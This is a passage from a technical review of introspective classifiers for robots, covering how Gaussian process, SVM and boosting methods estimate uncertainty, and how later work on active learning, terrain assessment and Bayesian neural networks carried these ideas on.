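The group first compared the real classifiers with these two by counting the wrong answers that a robot would accept at each entropy threshold. Most real classifiers fell between the two ideals, with the Gaussian process methods closest to the optimal one and the linear SVM and LogitBoost closer to the uniform one. The group then measured what share of each classifier's errors had probabilities near 0.5. By this measure, the SVMs and LogitBoost were overconfident even compared with the uniform classifier. The two results are compatible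 because the real classifiers made fewer errors than the simulated ones. Their published precision and recall imply error rates of about 2% to 4% on traffic lights and 11% to 15% on cars, compared with 25% in the simulation.

The simulation is good evidence that a large difference in introspection can change decisions when accuracy is the same. But the group designed the optimal classifier to be introspective, so its success is not evidence that any real classifier is introspective enough to change decisions.

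### Testing for one miss in ten million

Four classifiers made no catastrophic decisions in the original chart, but the number of test windows limits what such a zero can mean. Suppose that a classifier misses each object independently with probability *p*. The chance of no misses among *n* objects is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, known as the 95% upper bound:

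$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Data set | Objects in the test set | Upper bound on the miss rate after no misses |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 1,000 | about 1 in 330 |
| Cars | 2,000 | about 1 in 670 |
| Pedestrians | 8,000 | about 1 in 2,700 |

A classifier that missed none of the 8,000 pedestrians could therefore still miss up to one in 2,700. The group would have needed about 30 million pedestrians without a miss to lower that bound to one in ten million.

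The stop-or-go rule depends on a slightly different rate, the share of windows the robot drives through that contain an object. When *C* is 10 million, that share must be below one in 10 million. The pedestrian test had 16,000 background windows. Even if the robot had driven through all of them and missed no pedestrian, the upper bound on the share would be about one in 5,300. At values of *C* above a few thousand, which make up almost half of the experiment's scale, the results depend on a handful of windows.

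These bounds are also optimistic because they assume independent windows. The traffic light images came from a single drive through Paris, so many of them show the same light. Repeated runs show how much results vary with training, as they did for the linear Gaussian process classifier, but they add little information about new pedestrians if the test images are the same. A single error can also dominate an average over ten runs. When *C* is 10 million, one missed pedestrian in one run adds a million to the average, more than 60 times the cost of always stopping.

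Very small probabilities are as hard to learn as to test. The training sets had only 700 or 750 windows, which contain almost no information about events rarer than one in a thousand, so probabilities in this range depend mostly on the shape of the curve that turns a score into a probability. For example, the logistic curve 1/(1 + exp(−1.7*x*)), which has the same form as Platt's sigmoid, never differs from the normal curve Φ(*x*) by more than about 0.01, and a few hundred examples are too few to show which is right. But when *x* is −5.2, the normal curve gives a probability of one in ten million and the logistic curve gives about one in 7,000. A robot using the logistic curve would begin to stop when *C* passed about 7,000, while one using the normal curve would drive on until *C* reached 10 million.

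The proportion of objects to background in the training images also matters. The group used about one object for every two background windows, reasoning that a car can use three-dimensional data or maps to rule out most of each image. If a robot instead met an object in only one window in 1,000, a probability of 0.01 from a classifier trained on the group's mix would correspond to a real probability of about one in 50,000. The robot would stop far too often unless its developers corrected for the difference.

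The corrigendum's negative result is weak evidence for the same reasons. With so few costly mistakes, the experiment could have missed a real difference between the classifiers. A lower cost *C* would have allowed a better test. When *C* is 100, for instance, the threshold is about 0.01, which is above the gap in the SVMs' probabilities and high enough to test with 8,000 pedestrians. The group plotted results for such values of *C*, but neither the article nor the corrigendum discusses how the classifiers compared at those values.

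### Citations after the correction

In the group's online copy, the corrigendum comes after the article's 19 pages, and the abstract still contains the claim that better introspection leads to better decisions. The Technical University of Munich's online record of the article by Grimmett and colleagues has the same abstract and no note of a correction. It lists 34 citations in the Scopus database.

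Among later papers, *Introspective Perception* (2016), on predicting failures in robot vision, comes closest to repeating the withdrawn claim. It cites three papers from the Oxford group as showing that introspection "is better for real world robotics applications" that need a realistic assessment of accuracy. But it appeared in July 2016, a month after the article, so it may predate the corrigendum.

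*I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of how autonomous systems can give people grounds for trust, lists the Oxford work among studies that use Gaussian processes because their uncertainty grows away from the training data. In *Trust Your Robots!* (2021), Lee, Feng and colleagues cite the 2016 article for the idea of robots that reason about when they don't know. They also write that there is strong evidence that introspection makes robots more reliable, but they base this on other studies, which used records of past failures or inconsistencies between predictions. Their reference list includes the 2016 article but not its corrigendum, although Triebel co-wrote both the corrigendum and their paper.

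*Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) also lists the 2016 article in its references. In reviewing ways to estimate uncertainty, Rabiee and Biswas reject Gaussian processes for complex perception tasks because they require too much computation. They do not discuss whether these methods lead to safer decisions.

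## Can introspection be measured by one number and trained for?

The Oxford group judged introspection mostly by eye, from histograms and curves. A single score would make classifiers easier to compare, and a training algorithm could try to raise it. Triebel and colleagues attempted both a score and a training algorithm in their 2013 workshop paper.

### A correlation between error and uncertainty

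They started from the point-biserial correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation when one of the two variables has only two values. Here one variable is whether a label is wrong, and the other is its normalised entropy. For $n_1$ wrong and $n_2$ correct answers out of *n*, the coefficient is

$$r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{n_1 n_2}{n^2}}$$

where $\mu_1$ is the average entropy of the wrong answers, $\mu_2$ that of the correct ones, and *σ* the standard deviation over all answers. It runs from −1 to 1, and a high value means that errors tend to be more uncertain than correct answers. Take six predictions:

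| Probability of the chosen label | Normalised entropy | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.08 | correct |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | correct |
| 0.95 | 0.29 | correct |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | correct |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | wrong |
| 0.60 | 0.97 | wrong |

The wrong answers average 0.72 and the correct ones 0.23, and the standard deviation is 0.30, so *r* is 0.76. If the first wrong label had a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.90, *r* would fall to 0.43.

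The coefficient does not depend on the overall level of confidence. A classifier with an entropy of 0.001 on every correct answer and 0.002 on every error has a perfect *r* of 1, although it gives each wrong label a probability above 0.9998. If a classifier has the same entropy on every answer, *σ* is zero and *r* is undefined. If its entropies differ only slightly, *r* can be anything from −1 to 1.

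The coefficient also depends on the error rate. Suppose that the entropies of errors and of correct answers each have a standard deviation of 0.1, and that their means differ by 0.3. Then *r* is 0.83 if half the answers are wrong but only 0.29 if 1% are. If there are no errors, $\mu_1$ is undefined. Triebel and colleagues took the coefficient to be 0 in that case and objected that a classifier that is always right and always certain should score higher. They therefore dropped the square root and used only $(\mu_1 - \mu_2)/\sigma$.

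The range of this simplified score depends on the classifier's accuracy. Its maximum is 2 when half the answers are wrong, 3.3 when a tenth are wrong, and about 20 when one in 400 is wrong, so scores are hard to compare between classifiers that differ in accuracy. The group tried the score on stop signs and signs that prohibit lorries, with 200 images of each for training and 200 for testing.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Simplified score |
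|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, squared exponential kernel | 1.000 | −0.720 |
| Gaussian process, linear kernel | 1.000 | −0.863 |
| SVM, squared exponential kernel | 1.000 | −0.959 |
| SVM, linear kernel | 1.000 | −1.270 |
| LogitBoost | 1.000 | −196,189.581 |
| Confidence Boosting | 0.997 | 9.113 |

Triebel and colleagues read the table as further evidence that Gaussian process classifiers are more introspective than SVMs. But the first five classifiers made no errors, and their negative scores suggest that the software set the missing $\mu_1$ to zero. This leaves $-\mu_2/\sigma$, or minus the average entropy of the correct answers divided by its spread, which contains no information about mistakes. LogitBoost came last by a factor of more than 100,000 because its entropies were almost identical. It was right every time and, judging by the group's other road sign tests, very confident.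 The simplified score was meant to treat such classifiers more fairly.

Confidence Boosting, the group's new method, has a positive score because its one error had an entropy 9.1 standard deviations above the average for correct answers. The original coefficient would be about 0.46, and both values depend on a single image.

### The error-window curve

The 2016 article by Grimmett and colleagues leaves out the correlation and uses the error-window curve instead. If *z* is the probability that a classifier gives to the object class, the curve shows, for each half-width *w* from 0 to 0.5,

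$$W(w) = \frac{\text{number of errors with } |z - 0.5| \le w}{\text{number of errors}}$$

For the simple version of the corrigendum's "uniform" classifier, the curve is the straight line 2*w*, where *w* is the half-width. For the "optimal" classifier, whose errors all lie between 0.25 and 0.75, the curve rises twice as fast and reaches 1 at *w* = 0.25.

The group did not reduce the curve to a number, but twice the area under it would be a natural choice. This equals 1 minus the average gap between the two class probabilities over all errors. It is 0.5 for the uniform classifier and 0.75 for the optimal one. A classifier that is always unsure would score nearly 1, because the curve ignores correct answers. Grimmett and colleagues called the curve one side of "the introspective coin", with confidence in correct answers as the other.

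The curve also barely distinguishes between the errors that matter most when mistakes carry a very high penalty. A missed pedestrian with a probability of 0.01 enters the window at a half-width of 0.49, and one with a probability of one in ten million enters at 0.4999999. The two are indistinguishable on a plot, but in the stop-or-go experiment the robot stops for the first once the penalty for a miss exceeds 99, and for the second only when it reaches about ten million. A classifier with a good curve can therefore still make catastrophic decisions.

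### Two numbers instead of one

Working at the Technical University of Munich in 2015, Mund, Triebel and Cremers, in *Active Online Confidence Boosting for Efficient Object Classification*, abandoned the correlation because they found it usable only when correct and wrong answers are about equally common. They replaced it with two averages. With *h* as the uncertainty of an answer, between 0 and 1, they defined

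$$o = \frac{1}{K_f}\sum_{\text{wrong}} (1 - h), \qquad u = \frac{1}{K_c}\sum_{\text{correct}} h$$

where $K_f$ and $K_c$ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers. They called *o* the overconfidence and *u* the underconfidence. In the six-prediction example, *o* is 0.28 and *u* is 0.23. The difference $\mu_1 - \mu_2$ in the correlation is simply 1 − *o* − *u*, so the two averages keep apart what the correlation combines.

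The next table shows the measures for four classifiers, each with ten errors in 100 answers. Three are from the first worked example, and the fourth gives every label a probability of 0.51.

| Classifier | Probability when right / wrong | Correlation *r* | Twice the window area | *o* | *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 / 0.55 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.99 / 0.99 | undefined | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
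| C | 0.90 / 0.90 | undefined | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Always unsure | 0.51 / 0.51 | undefined | 0.98 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Only *o* and *u* together describe all four classifiers sensibly. The always-unsure classifier beats A on the window curve, but its *u* of 1 reveals the flaw. When a classifier's confidence is unrelated to its correctness, *o* and *u* add up to about 1, as in the last three rows.

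The measure *o* differs from overconfidence in the usual sense, which means assigning higher probabilities than accuracy justifies. Classifier C is perfectly calibrated, yet its *o* is 0.53 because it makes its errors at a probability of 0.90, where a calibrated classifier is wrong 10% of the time. Like every measure here, *o* is undefined for a classifier that makes no errors.

### "An uncertainty of 0.9"

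The 2016 standard of Grimmett and colleagues, one mistake in ten at an uncertainty of 0.9, works for probabilities but not for normalised entropy. With two classes, a calibrated classifier errs at these rates:

| Normalised entropy | Probability of the favoured label | Error rate if calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.987 | 1.3% |
| 0.47 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 0.684 | 31.6% |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% |

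A classifier that followed the proposal literally, with 10% errors at an entropy of 0.9, would be underconfident by more than 20 percentage points. If the same rule extended to other values, an uncertainty of 0.1 would presumably mean nine errors in ten, so the classifier would be wrong most often when it was most certain.

Entropy cannot replace probability in such a rule when there are more than two classes. With three classes, the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.773, 0.1135, 0.1135) both have a normalised entropy of 0.63, but a calibrated classifier would be wrong half the time in the first case and 23% of the time in the second.

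The article does not compare stated probabilities with error rates for any of its seven classifiers, so it does not show how well calibrated they were.

### Choosing introspective weak learners

The 2013 version of Confidence Boosting modifies AdaBoost, an older relative of LogitBoost. AdaBoost builds a strong classifier from decision stumps, each of which compares a single feature with a threshold. All training examples start with equal weight. In each round, the algorithm finds a stump for every feature and keeps the one with the lowest weighted error *ε*. It then multiplies the weight of every example that stump misclassified by (1 − *ε*)/*ε*, which is 4 if *ε* is 0.2, so that those examples count more in later rounds. The final label is the sign of the sum of the chosen stumps' votes, each weighted by ln((1 − *ε*)/*ε*).

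Triebel and colleagues changed only how the algorithm chooses stumps. It keeps the stump with the highest correlation between error and uncertainty, in either the original or the simplified form. A stump outputs only yes or no, so they passed the feature's distance from the threshold through the cumulative normal curve to get a probability, and computed the entropy from that. They left the weight update unchanged, so a confident mistake gained no more weight than a doubtful one.

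The chosen stumps are less accurate than AdaBoost's, and the group proposed compensating by using more stumps. The group also considered selecting stumps by both accuracy and introspection, but wanted to avoid the extra parameter this would add. It did not prove that a sum of introspective stumps is itself introspective.

To test this, the group trained AdaBoost and Confidence Boosting on the stop and lorry signs, then showed the roadworks sign to both. Both were fairly uncertain, Confidence Boosting more so than AdaBoost. This only weakly supports the method, because the test covers one unfamiliar sign and does not show how uncertain the two were about familiar ones. Less accurate stumps would also be a simpler explanation for the difference. A stump with a weighted error of 0.05 counts for 2.9 in the sum, while one with an error of 0.3 counts for only 0.85. If the probability depends on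 the size of the sum, as in LogitBoost, less accurate stumps bring every probability closer to 0.5, whether the label is right or wrong. The paper does not describe how the group converted the sum into a probability.

### Raising the weight of confident mistakes

Mund and colleagues built the idea into the weight update. They wanted a classifier for active learning, where a confident mistake is especially harmful because the classifier never sends that example to a person for labeling.

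They started from an online form of gradient boosting, which learns from one example at a time. Its weak learners were small random forests that can also be updated one example at a time. For each new labelled example, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It gives the example a weight of 1 and sets a running total *g* to 0.
2. It updates the first weak learner with the example at its current weight.
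3. It measures how far that learner's new prediction agrees with the true label and adds the result to *g*.
4. It sets the example's weight to exp(−*g*) and moves on to the next weak learner.

An example that the early learners get wrong therefore reaches the later ones with a higher weight. In ordinary gradient boosting with *C* classes, agreement is the probability given to the true class minus 1/*C*. Confidence Boosting replaces it with

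$$a = \begin{cases} 1 - h & \text{if the prediction is correct} \\[4pt] -\left(1 - \dfrac{h}{C-1}\right) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

With two classes this does what the name promises. A completely confident mistake has an agreement of −1 and multiplies the weight by 2.7, while a completely uncertain one leaves it unchanged. With more classes, however, dividing by *C* − 1 nearly removes the effect of confidence on mistakes. Suppose there are six classes. A confident prediction gives its label 0.75 and each other class 0.05, and a doubtful one gives its label 0.40, a rival class 0.30 and the rest 0.075 each. When the doubtful prediction is wrong, the rival is the true class. One weak learner then multiplies the weight by these factors:

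| Prediction | Ordinary gradient boosting | Confidence Boosting | Confidence Boosting without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and correct | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Doubtful and correct | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Doubtful and wrong | 0.88 | 2.30 | 1.17 |
| Confident and wrong | 1.12 | 2.44 | 1.59 |

Ordinary gradient boosting lowers the weight of the doubtful mistake, because the true class still got more than one sixth. Confidence Boosting more than doubles the weight of both mistakes and treats them almost alike. Without the division, the confident mistake would gain clearly more weight than the doubtful one. Mund and colleagues kept the division because it improved their results substantially, which suggests that much of the improvement came from emphasising all mistakes rather than confident ones in particular.

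They tested the method on six data sets with 100 runs each. Four were standard machine learning sets, including handwritten digits and letters. The fifth had 58,372 images of 89 household objects in 17 classes, for which they used only the depth measurements, and the sixth had 1,496 segments of three-dimensional scans of a car park. The averages with active learning were:

| Data set | *o*, gradient boosting | *o*, Confidence Boosting | Errors, gradient boosting | Errors, Confidence Boosting |
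|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household objects | 0.106 | 0.096 | 18.2% | 11.7% |
| Car park | 0.239 | 0.163 | 14.6% | 5.2% |
| USPS digits | 0.165 | 0.152 | 11.2% | 7.3% |
| Letters | 0.140 | 0.134 | 18.8% | 8.4% |
| Pen-written digits | 0.219 | 0.168 | 9.8% | 3.4% |
| DNA | 0.126 | 0.087 | 8.7% | 7.2% |

Errors and *o* were both lower with Confidence Boosting in every row, but on most data sets errors fell much more than *o* did. On letters, errors fell by more than half while *o* barely changed. The pattern was the same when training data were selected at random, with fewer errors on all six sets, so the benefit did not depend on asking a person about uncertain inputs.

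Mund and colleagues published no table of *u*, although they had defined it as the necessary counterpart of *o*. Their histograms for the DNA data show that Confidence Boosting lowered confidence in both correct and wrong answers, but lowered it more for wrong ones. They also plotted the share of errors below a confidence threshold against the share of correct answers above it, for a range of thresholds. This curve depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, and for the pen-written digits it was better for Confidence Boosting than for gradient boosting. This is the paper's best evidence that the method improves the ranking and doesn't merely lower confidence.

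A Gaussian process classifier was too slow to train on most of the data sets. On the DNA data set, it made fewer errors (5.5%) and was slightly less overconfident than Confidence Boosting, but took far longer to run. For a robot that learns while a person waits, Confidence Boosting may be the better compromise.

### The same name in 2025

Zoppi and Popov (2025), in *Confidence ensembles*, also describe a method called Confidence Boosting, or ConfBoost, but it changes the weights by a different rule. It trains a base classifier of any type on a weighted sample of the data, then measures the classifier's confidence on each training example, by default as its highest class probability. If the confidence is below a threshold, the method multiplies the example's weight by a learning rate (2 in the experiments). Otherwise it divides the weight by that rate. It then draws a new sample and trains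 the next classifier.

The rule does not depend on whether the prediction was correct. It halves the weight of confident mistakes, which the Munich method was designed to emphasise, and doubles the weight of correct but doubtful answers. If a mistake and a doubtful answer start with equal weight, the doubtful answer has 64 times the weight of the mistake after three such rounds. The advantage is that the rule needs no labels, so it also works with methods that look for anomalies in unlabelled data.

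Zoppi and Popov tested ConfBoost on 23 tables of data from network traffic, hard disks and industrial equipment. They measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect labels and about 0 for guessing. ConfBoost raised the average from 0.747 to 0.805 for decision trees, but only from 0.796 to 0.798 for random forests. Part of the smaller gain may come from the search for good settings, because the ConfBoost averages use the best of 54 configurations for each base classifier and data set, while the base classifiers ran with essentially default settings.

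They also removed whole categories of attack or fault from the training data and counted how many of these the classifier still labelled as anomalies. The share rose from 0.426 to 0.667 for decision trees. This result is useful for intrusion detection, but it doesn't measure introspection, because "anomaly" was the right answer and the classifier could give it. In the Oxford road sign test, every available label was wrong.

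Zoppi and Popov say the only other work that uses confidence while learning the model is an unpublished 2023 technical report that Popov co-wrote. They cite neither the 2013 Oxford paper nor the 2015 Munich paper, which both did this under the same name.

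## Did better uncertainty help robots learn and drive?

When the simulated stop-or-go robot was unsure about an image, it could only stop. A robot that keeps learning can also use its uncertainty to pick which examples a person should label next. In 2013, Triebel and colleagues tested whether an introspective classifier picks better examples than an SVM. Their task was to mark traffic lights on maps for self-driving cars. People usually did this by hand, route by route, which was expensive. The group wanted software to find the lights in recorded video and a person to settle only the doubtful cases.

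*Semantic Categorization of Outdoor Scenes with Uncertainty Estimates* had already proposed that a robot could use its classifier's uncertainty to choose the next observation for a person to label. Its Gaussian process classifier reported uncertainty when the test data contained classes missing from the training data.

### Classify, ask, retrain

Triebel and colleagues used the informative vector machine (IVM), the cheaper Gaussian process classifier, with an active set of 20% of the training data. Their software worked in rounds, which they called epochs:

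1. It trains an IVM on all the examples labelled so far.
2. It classifies the next 1,000 image windows and calculates the normalised entropy of each result.
3. It sets aside the windows with an entropy above 0.97 and ranks them from most to least uncertain.
4. A person labels the top 50, or all of them if there are fewer.
5. The software adds these windows to the training set and starts again with the next batch.

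Chernova and Veloso's agents had to wait for a teacher in the middle of a task. Here the questions come after the drive, so they take a person's time but put nobody in danger.

The entropy cut-off of 0.97 is strict. It corresponds to a probability of about 0.6 for the favoured label, so the software shows the person only windows with a probability between roughly 0.4 and 0.6. If it gives a wrong label a probability of 0.7, the entropy is 0.88 and the person never sees the window. Even the Gaussian process classifiers' uncertainty about unfamiliar road signs would often have been below this cut-off.

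Triebel (2014), in *Approaches for Efficient and Autonomous Learning in Robotics and Computer Vision*, argues that an overconfident classifier cannot improve on the examples it gets wrong. This is slightly too strong, because labeling a window the classifier is unsure about can shift the decision boundary and correct a confident mistake nearby. But a confident mistake far from every such window is likely to persist through many rounds.

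### The cross-over experiment

If an IVM ends up more accurate than an SVM after several rounds, it may have selected better examples to be labelled, or it may learn more from the same labels. Triebel and colleagues separated these explanations with a cross-over experiment.

They trained an IVM and an SVM with the same type of kernel on the same 200 traffic lights and 200 background windows. Both then classified the same 1,000 new windows, half of them lights, and each selected up to 50 with an entropy above 0.97. Adding each selection to the original 400 examples produced two training sets. They trained a new IVM and a new SVM on each set, tested all four on another 1,000 windows, and repeated the procedure 100 times.

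Suppose an IVM trained on examples chosen by an IVM has a recall of 0.98, and an SVM trained on examples chosen by an SVM has a recall of 0.96. The gap could come from the classifiers or from the examples, and swapping the training sets helps separate the two. If the IVM still has 0.98 and the SVM 0.96, the IVM is the better learner and the choice of examples made no difference. If the scores swap too, the choice of examples explains the whole gap.

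In the real experiment, both kinds of classifier did better with the examples the IVM had chosen than with those the SVM had chosen, and the difference was significant at the 95% level. The SVM's result is more surprising, because an SVM selects examples near its own boundary, which might be expected to help it most.

The improvement was small. The group's chart of precision and recall runs only from 0.95 to 1, so no gain could exceed five percentage points. All 100 repetitions used samples from one drive through central Paris, a video of about seven and a half minutes (11,179 frames at 25 frames a second). The significance test therefore supports the result for new samples from this video, but not necessarily for other streets.

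### Did both classifiers ask equally many questions?

Each classifier could select "up to" 50 windows, but Triebel and colleagues do not report how many each one selected. If the IVM selected 50 and the SVM only 20, the new classifiers would have had 450 training examples in one case and 420 in the other. The extra 30 examples could then explain the improvement.

The SVM may well have fallen short of the quota of 50 questions. A classifier with precision and recall of at least 0.95 makes at most about 50 errors on 1,000 balanced windows. If it is well calibrated, about 45% of its labels with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6 are wrong, so 50 questions in that range would include 22 or 23 errors, nearly half of the maximum. An overconfident classifier makes more of its errors at higher probabilities, so it would probably have fewer windows to ask about.

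An earlier workshop version of the study, *Introspective Active Learning for Scalable Semantic Mapping* by Triebel, Grimmett and colleagues, is more convincing on this point. Each classifier chose ten examples, so the two training sets were the same size. Both kinds of classifier again did better when trained on the IVM's choices, this time at a significance level above 99.9%.

Equal numbers also rule out the explanation that the IVM was merely less confident about everything. Halving all of the SVM's entropies would leave the same ten windows at the top of its list, so the IVM must have ranked the windows differently, and in a way that helped both classifiers. This is better evidence of a difference in ranking than the group's plots of accepted answers, which compared the classifiers at equal entropies.

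A likely reason is that averaging moves windows with a large variance up the IVM's list, but better kernel settings could also have improved its choice of windows to label.

The experiment also does not show that SVMs in general lead to poor choices of which examples to label. Triebel and colleagues mention a method by Tong and Koller (2002) that selects examples for an SVM by how far their labels would narrow down the set of boundaries that still fit the data. This method takes many boundaries into account when selecting examples, even though the SVM uses only one to classify. Triebel and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

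### Eleven rounds of questions

In a longer experiment, the group had each classifier select which windows should be labelled over 11 epochs. Both began with 50 traffic lights and 500 background windows from the first 5,800 frames. Each later batch of 1,000 windows came from the rest of the video and had about one light for every ten background windows. The group averaged the results over 100 runs.

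The IVM started with a lower F1 score than the SVM but overtook it by epoch 2 and stayed ahead, with non-overlapping 95% confidence intervals. Most of its improvement came in the first three rounds. For both classifiers, asking about uncertain windows raised the score faster than adding random ones, so even the SVM's uncertainty was useful for choosing which windows to ask about.

Much of this advantage over random selection probably came from finding lights, which were rare. A random set of 50 windows would contain only four or five lights. The IVM's 27 least certain windows in the first round were all lights, and labelling them would increase the number of lights in the training set by half. By epoch 3 the IVM classified lights of this kind with high confidence, and by epoch 10 its uncertain windows were a more even mix of lights and background.

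The person would have had to answer at most about 100 questions for the IVM, or about ten a round, although the limit was 50 a round for ten rounds. Few windows passed the 0.97 cut-off, and the group's plot shows the IVM's training set growing from 550 examples to fewer than 650. Triebel and colleagues give no such count for the SVM. If the SVM produced fewer questions, some of the IVM's faster progress came from having more answers. Plotting the F1 score against the number of answers instead of the number of rounds would have been fairer, since answering takes up a person's time.

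The questions and the test windows also came from the same part of the video, which lasts less than four minutes. A light the person labelled in one round could therefore appear in the next test batch, seen from a few metres farther along the road. This is useful for mapping that street, since one answer should help with every view of the same light, but it makes the rising scores weak evidence of better performance on lights in other streets.

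The group illustrated the benefit on a map of one Paris street, colouring each light by the share of its views that the classifier had detected. By epoch 2 the map was better than one from a classifier trained once, and the number of false alarms had fallen sharply. The test replayed recorded images, and no car drove with the map. The dataset's labels presumably replaced the person answering questions, since 100 runs would have meant thousands of questions.

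### Forgetting old examples

A robot that adds examples for years will eventually run out of memory and computing time, so Triebel and colleagues also tested a version that discards training examples. When the training set exceeds a target size, the software trims the set back to that size by removing the least informative examples, which are those that least reduced the entropy of the hidden function in the last round of training.

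The group acknowledged that this rule has a weakness because it judges examples one at a time. Two pictures of the same unusual light may each seem dispensable because the other contains nearly the same information, but if the software removes both, that information is lost.

With its training set capped at the original 550 examples, the IVM performed as well as it did without a cap. But the uncapped version gained at most about 100 examples, so the capped version discarded less than a sixth of all the examples it had collected. A car that learned for several years would have to discard nearly all of its examples, which is a much harder test. The group expected the result to depend on the dataset and called for more extensive experiments.

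The workshop paper describes the method as a way to forget "stale data", but the rule does not depend on the data's age. If a city replaced its traffic lights with a new design, the old examples might still reduce the entropy a great deal, and the software would then keep them even though they no longer helped the car.

Removing examples that are not support vectors leaves an SVM's current boundary unchanged if the settings stay the same. This does not limit memory use, because the number of support vectors can also grow. In the workshop experiment, it grew rapidly with the training set, while the capped IVM's active set stayed the same size.

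### Training time

Training took about 1.5 seconds for the IVM and ten minutes for the SVM. If both retrained in all 11 epochs, the IVM would take less than 20 seconds in total and the SVM nearly two hours, a large difference for a person waiting to answer the next questions.

Most of the gap in training time comes from how the group chose the settings. For the SVM, the software tried 12 values for each of two settings, or 144 combinations, and tested each with ten-fold cross-validation. That made 1,440 training runs in ten minutes, or about 0.4 seconds each. The IVM's 1.5 seconds also include a search for good kernel settings, but only a few rounds.

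The comparison is therefore reasonable for the two procedures as the group used them, but it does not show that SVMs are inherently slow. A search over four values per setting with five-fold cross-validation would take 80 runs and perhaps half a minute. The group could also have reused the previous epoch's settings, since each round added only a few examples.

### Ground that a robot can cross

In *Learning to assess terrain from human demonstration using an introspective Gaussian-process classifier*, Berczi, Posner and Barfoot (2015) applied the Oxford group's idea to judging whether an outdoor robot can drive over the ground ahead. An operator drives the robot for a short time and supervises as it collects examples of ground it can and cannot cross. The robot then predicts for itself whether it can cross new terrain.

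After such a short lesson, much of the terrain will be unfamiliar, which is where a Gaussian process classifier should have the greatest advantage. Berczi and colleagues chose one for its introspective abilities. They also described the terrain with more features than earlier methods used, so that the classifier could better distinguish the training examples.

In tests on real data, the method classified terrain and estimated uncertainty better than existing methods. This suggests that introspection helps with more than road signs and traffic lights. But the additional features could improve any classifier's uncertainty estimates. The results also show only that the predictions were better, which does not guarantee that a robot gets stuck less often.

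A robot could use such predictions to plan a route. In *Planning Most-Likely Paths From Overhead Imagery*, Murphy and Newman used a Gaussian process classifier to estimate the probability of each terrain type at every location in an overhead image. A second Gaussian process estimated how hard each type would be to cross at each location, since the same type can be harder to cross in some places than in others. They combined the probabilities with these estimates and gave the result to a path planner.

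Suppose crossing grass costs 2 and crossing marsh costs 50, and the classifier gives a location a 0.7 probability of grass and 0.3 of marsh. A planner that uses only the more probable label expects a cost of 2. Weighting the costs by the probabilities gives 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 50 = 16.4, so a detour over gravel at a cost of 10 becomes worthwhile. If the classifier were overconfident and gave grass a probability of 0.99, the expected cost would be only about 2.5, and the robot would drive into what could be marsh. Weighting by probability therefore helps only if the probabilities are realistic.

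### Robots in operation

In *Don't Make the Same Mistakes Again and Again*, Del Duchetto, Kucukyilmaz and colleagues (2018) analysed navigation failures and recoveries from a mobile robot's long-term autonomous operation. They then developed a system in which a person shows the robot how to get out of trouble, and the robot gradually learns to recover from similar situations by itself. Gaussian processes detect the failures in real time and help produce the recovery.

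This is closer to everyday use than replaying a video of Paris, but the robot needs help because its navigation has failed, whereas the Oxford software requested help because a label was doubtful. A robot that detects a failure once it is under way can often back out of a blocked corridor, but a car needs the warning before it drives through a red light because it cannot undo the mistake.

*Real-time Spatial-temporal Traversability Assessment via Feature-based Sparse Gaussian Process* (2025) describes a mapping system that a wheeled vehicle used to navigate complex outdoor terrain. The system estimates features such as elevation, gradient and curvature from three-dimensional scans, using sparse Gaussian processes, which reduce computation as the IVM did. It then scores how easily the vehicle can cross each patch of ground, based on slope, flatness, gradient and uncertainty, and combines new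 scans with earlier ones. It runs in real time with a graphics processor computing the feature estimates.

In simulations, the method was more accurate and needed less computation than existing ones. Uncertainty is only one of several factors in the system, so these gains do not show how much it contributed. Researchers could test this by driving the same vehicle over the same ground with and without the uncertainty term, then counting how often it got stuck and how often it took a needless detour.

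## Which ideas carried over into deep failure prediction?

In the years after the first Oxford paper, deep neural networks replaced hand-designed features in most robot vision. Researchers still wanted classifiers that averaged over many models and were less confident far from the training data, two properties the Oxford group had valued in Gaussian process classifiers. But both ideas also had a separate history in neural network research, and only some of the later work cites the Oxford papers. Several robotics groups gave up a third Oxford idea, that a classifier's own output should show when it may be wrong, and trained separate programs to predict failures.

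### Averaging over networks

A neural network's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an image into class probabilities. Ordinary training produces one set of weights, much as training an SVM produces one boundary. A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of all plausible sets of weights, as a Gaussian process classifier averages the predictions of all plausible functions.

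This idea came from outside robotics. MacKay described a Bayesian framework for neural networks in 1992, two decades before the Oxford papers. The average was hard to compute for networks with millions of weights. Gal and Ghahramani (2016) approximated it with dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. They left dropout on after training, passed each image through the network several times and averaged the results. If six of ten passes give "stop sign" a probability of 0.99 and four give it 0.2, the average is 0.67. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017) trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions, a method called deep ensembles.

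*Introspective Robot Perception using Smoothed Predictions from Bayesian Neural Networks* (Feng, Durner and colleagues, 2021) connected this research to the Oxford work. Triebel was a co-author, and the paper cites the 2016 Oxford article and lists "introspective classification" as a keyword. The group added three layers of 1,024 units to ResNet50, a standard image network. They applied dropout only near the end, so the 50 passes for each image repeated only the last few layers. They also tried Laplace's method, which here places a normal distribution around the trained weights.

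The networks were trained on a public collection of household objects in 51 classes and tested on the paper's own recordings of similar objects. They were also shown objects from classes missing from the training data.

| | Ordinary network | Dropout sampling | Laplace's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.8% | 57.7% | 57.6% |
| Typical probability of the true class | 0.035 | 0.124 | 0.098 |
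| Chance that a mistake is more uncertain than a correct answer | 0.750 | 0.775 | 0.779 |
| Chance that an unfamiliar object is more uncertain than a correct answer | 0.664 | 0.783 | 0.782 |

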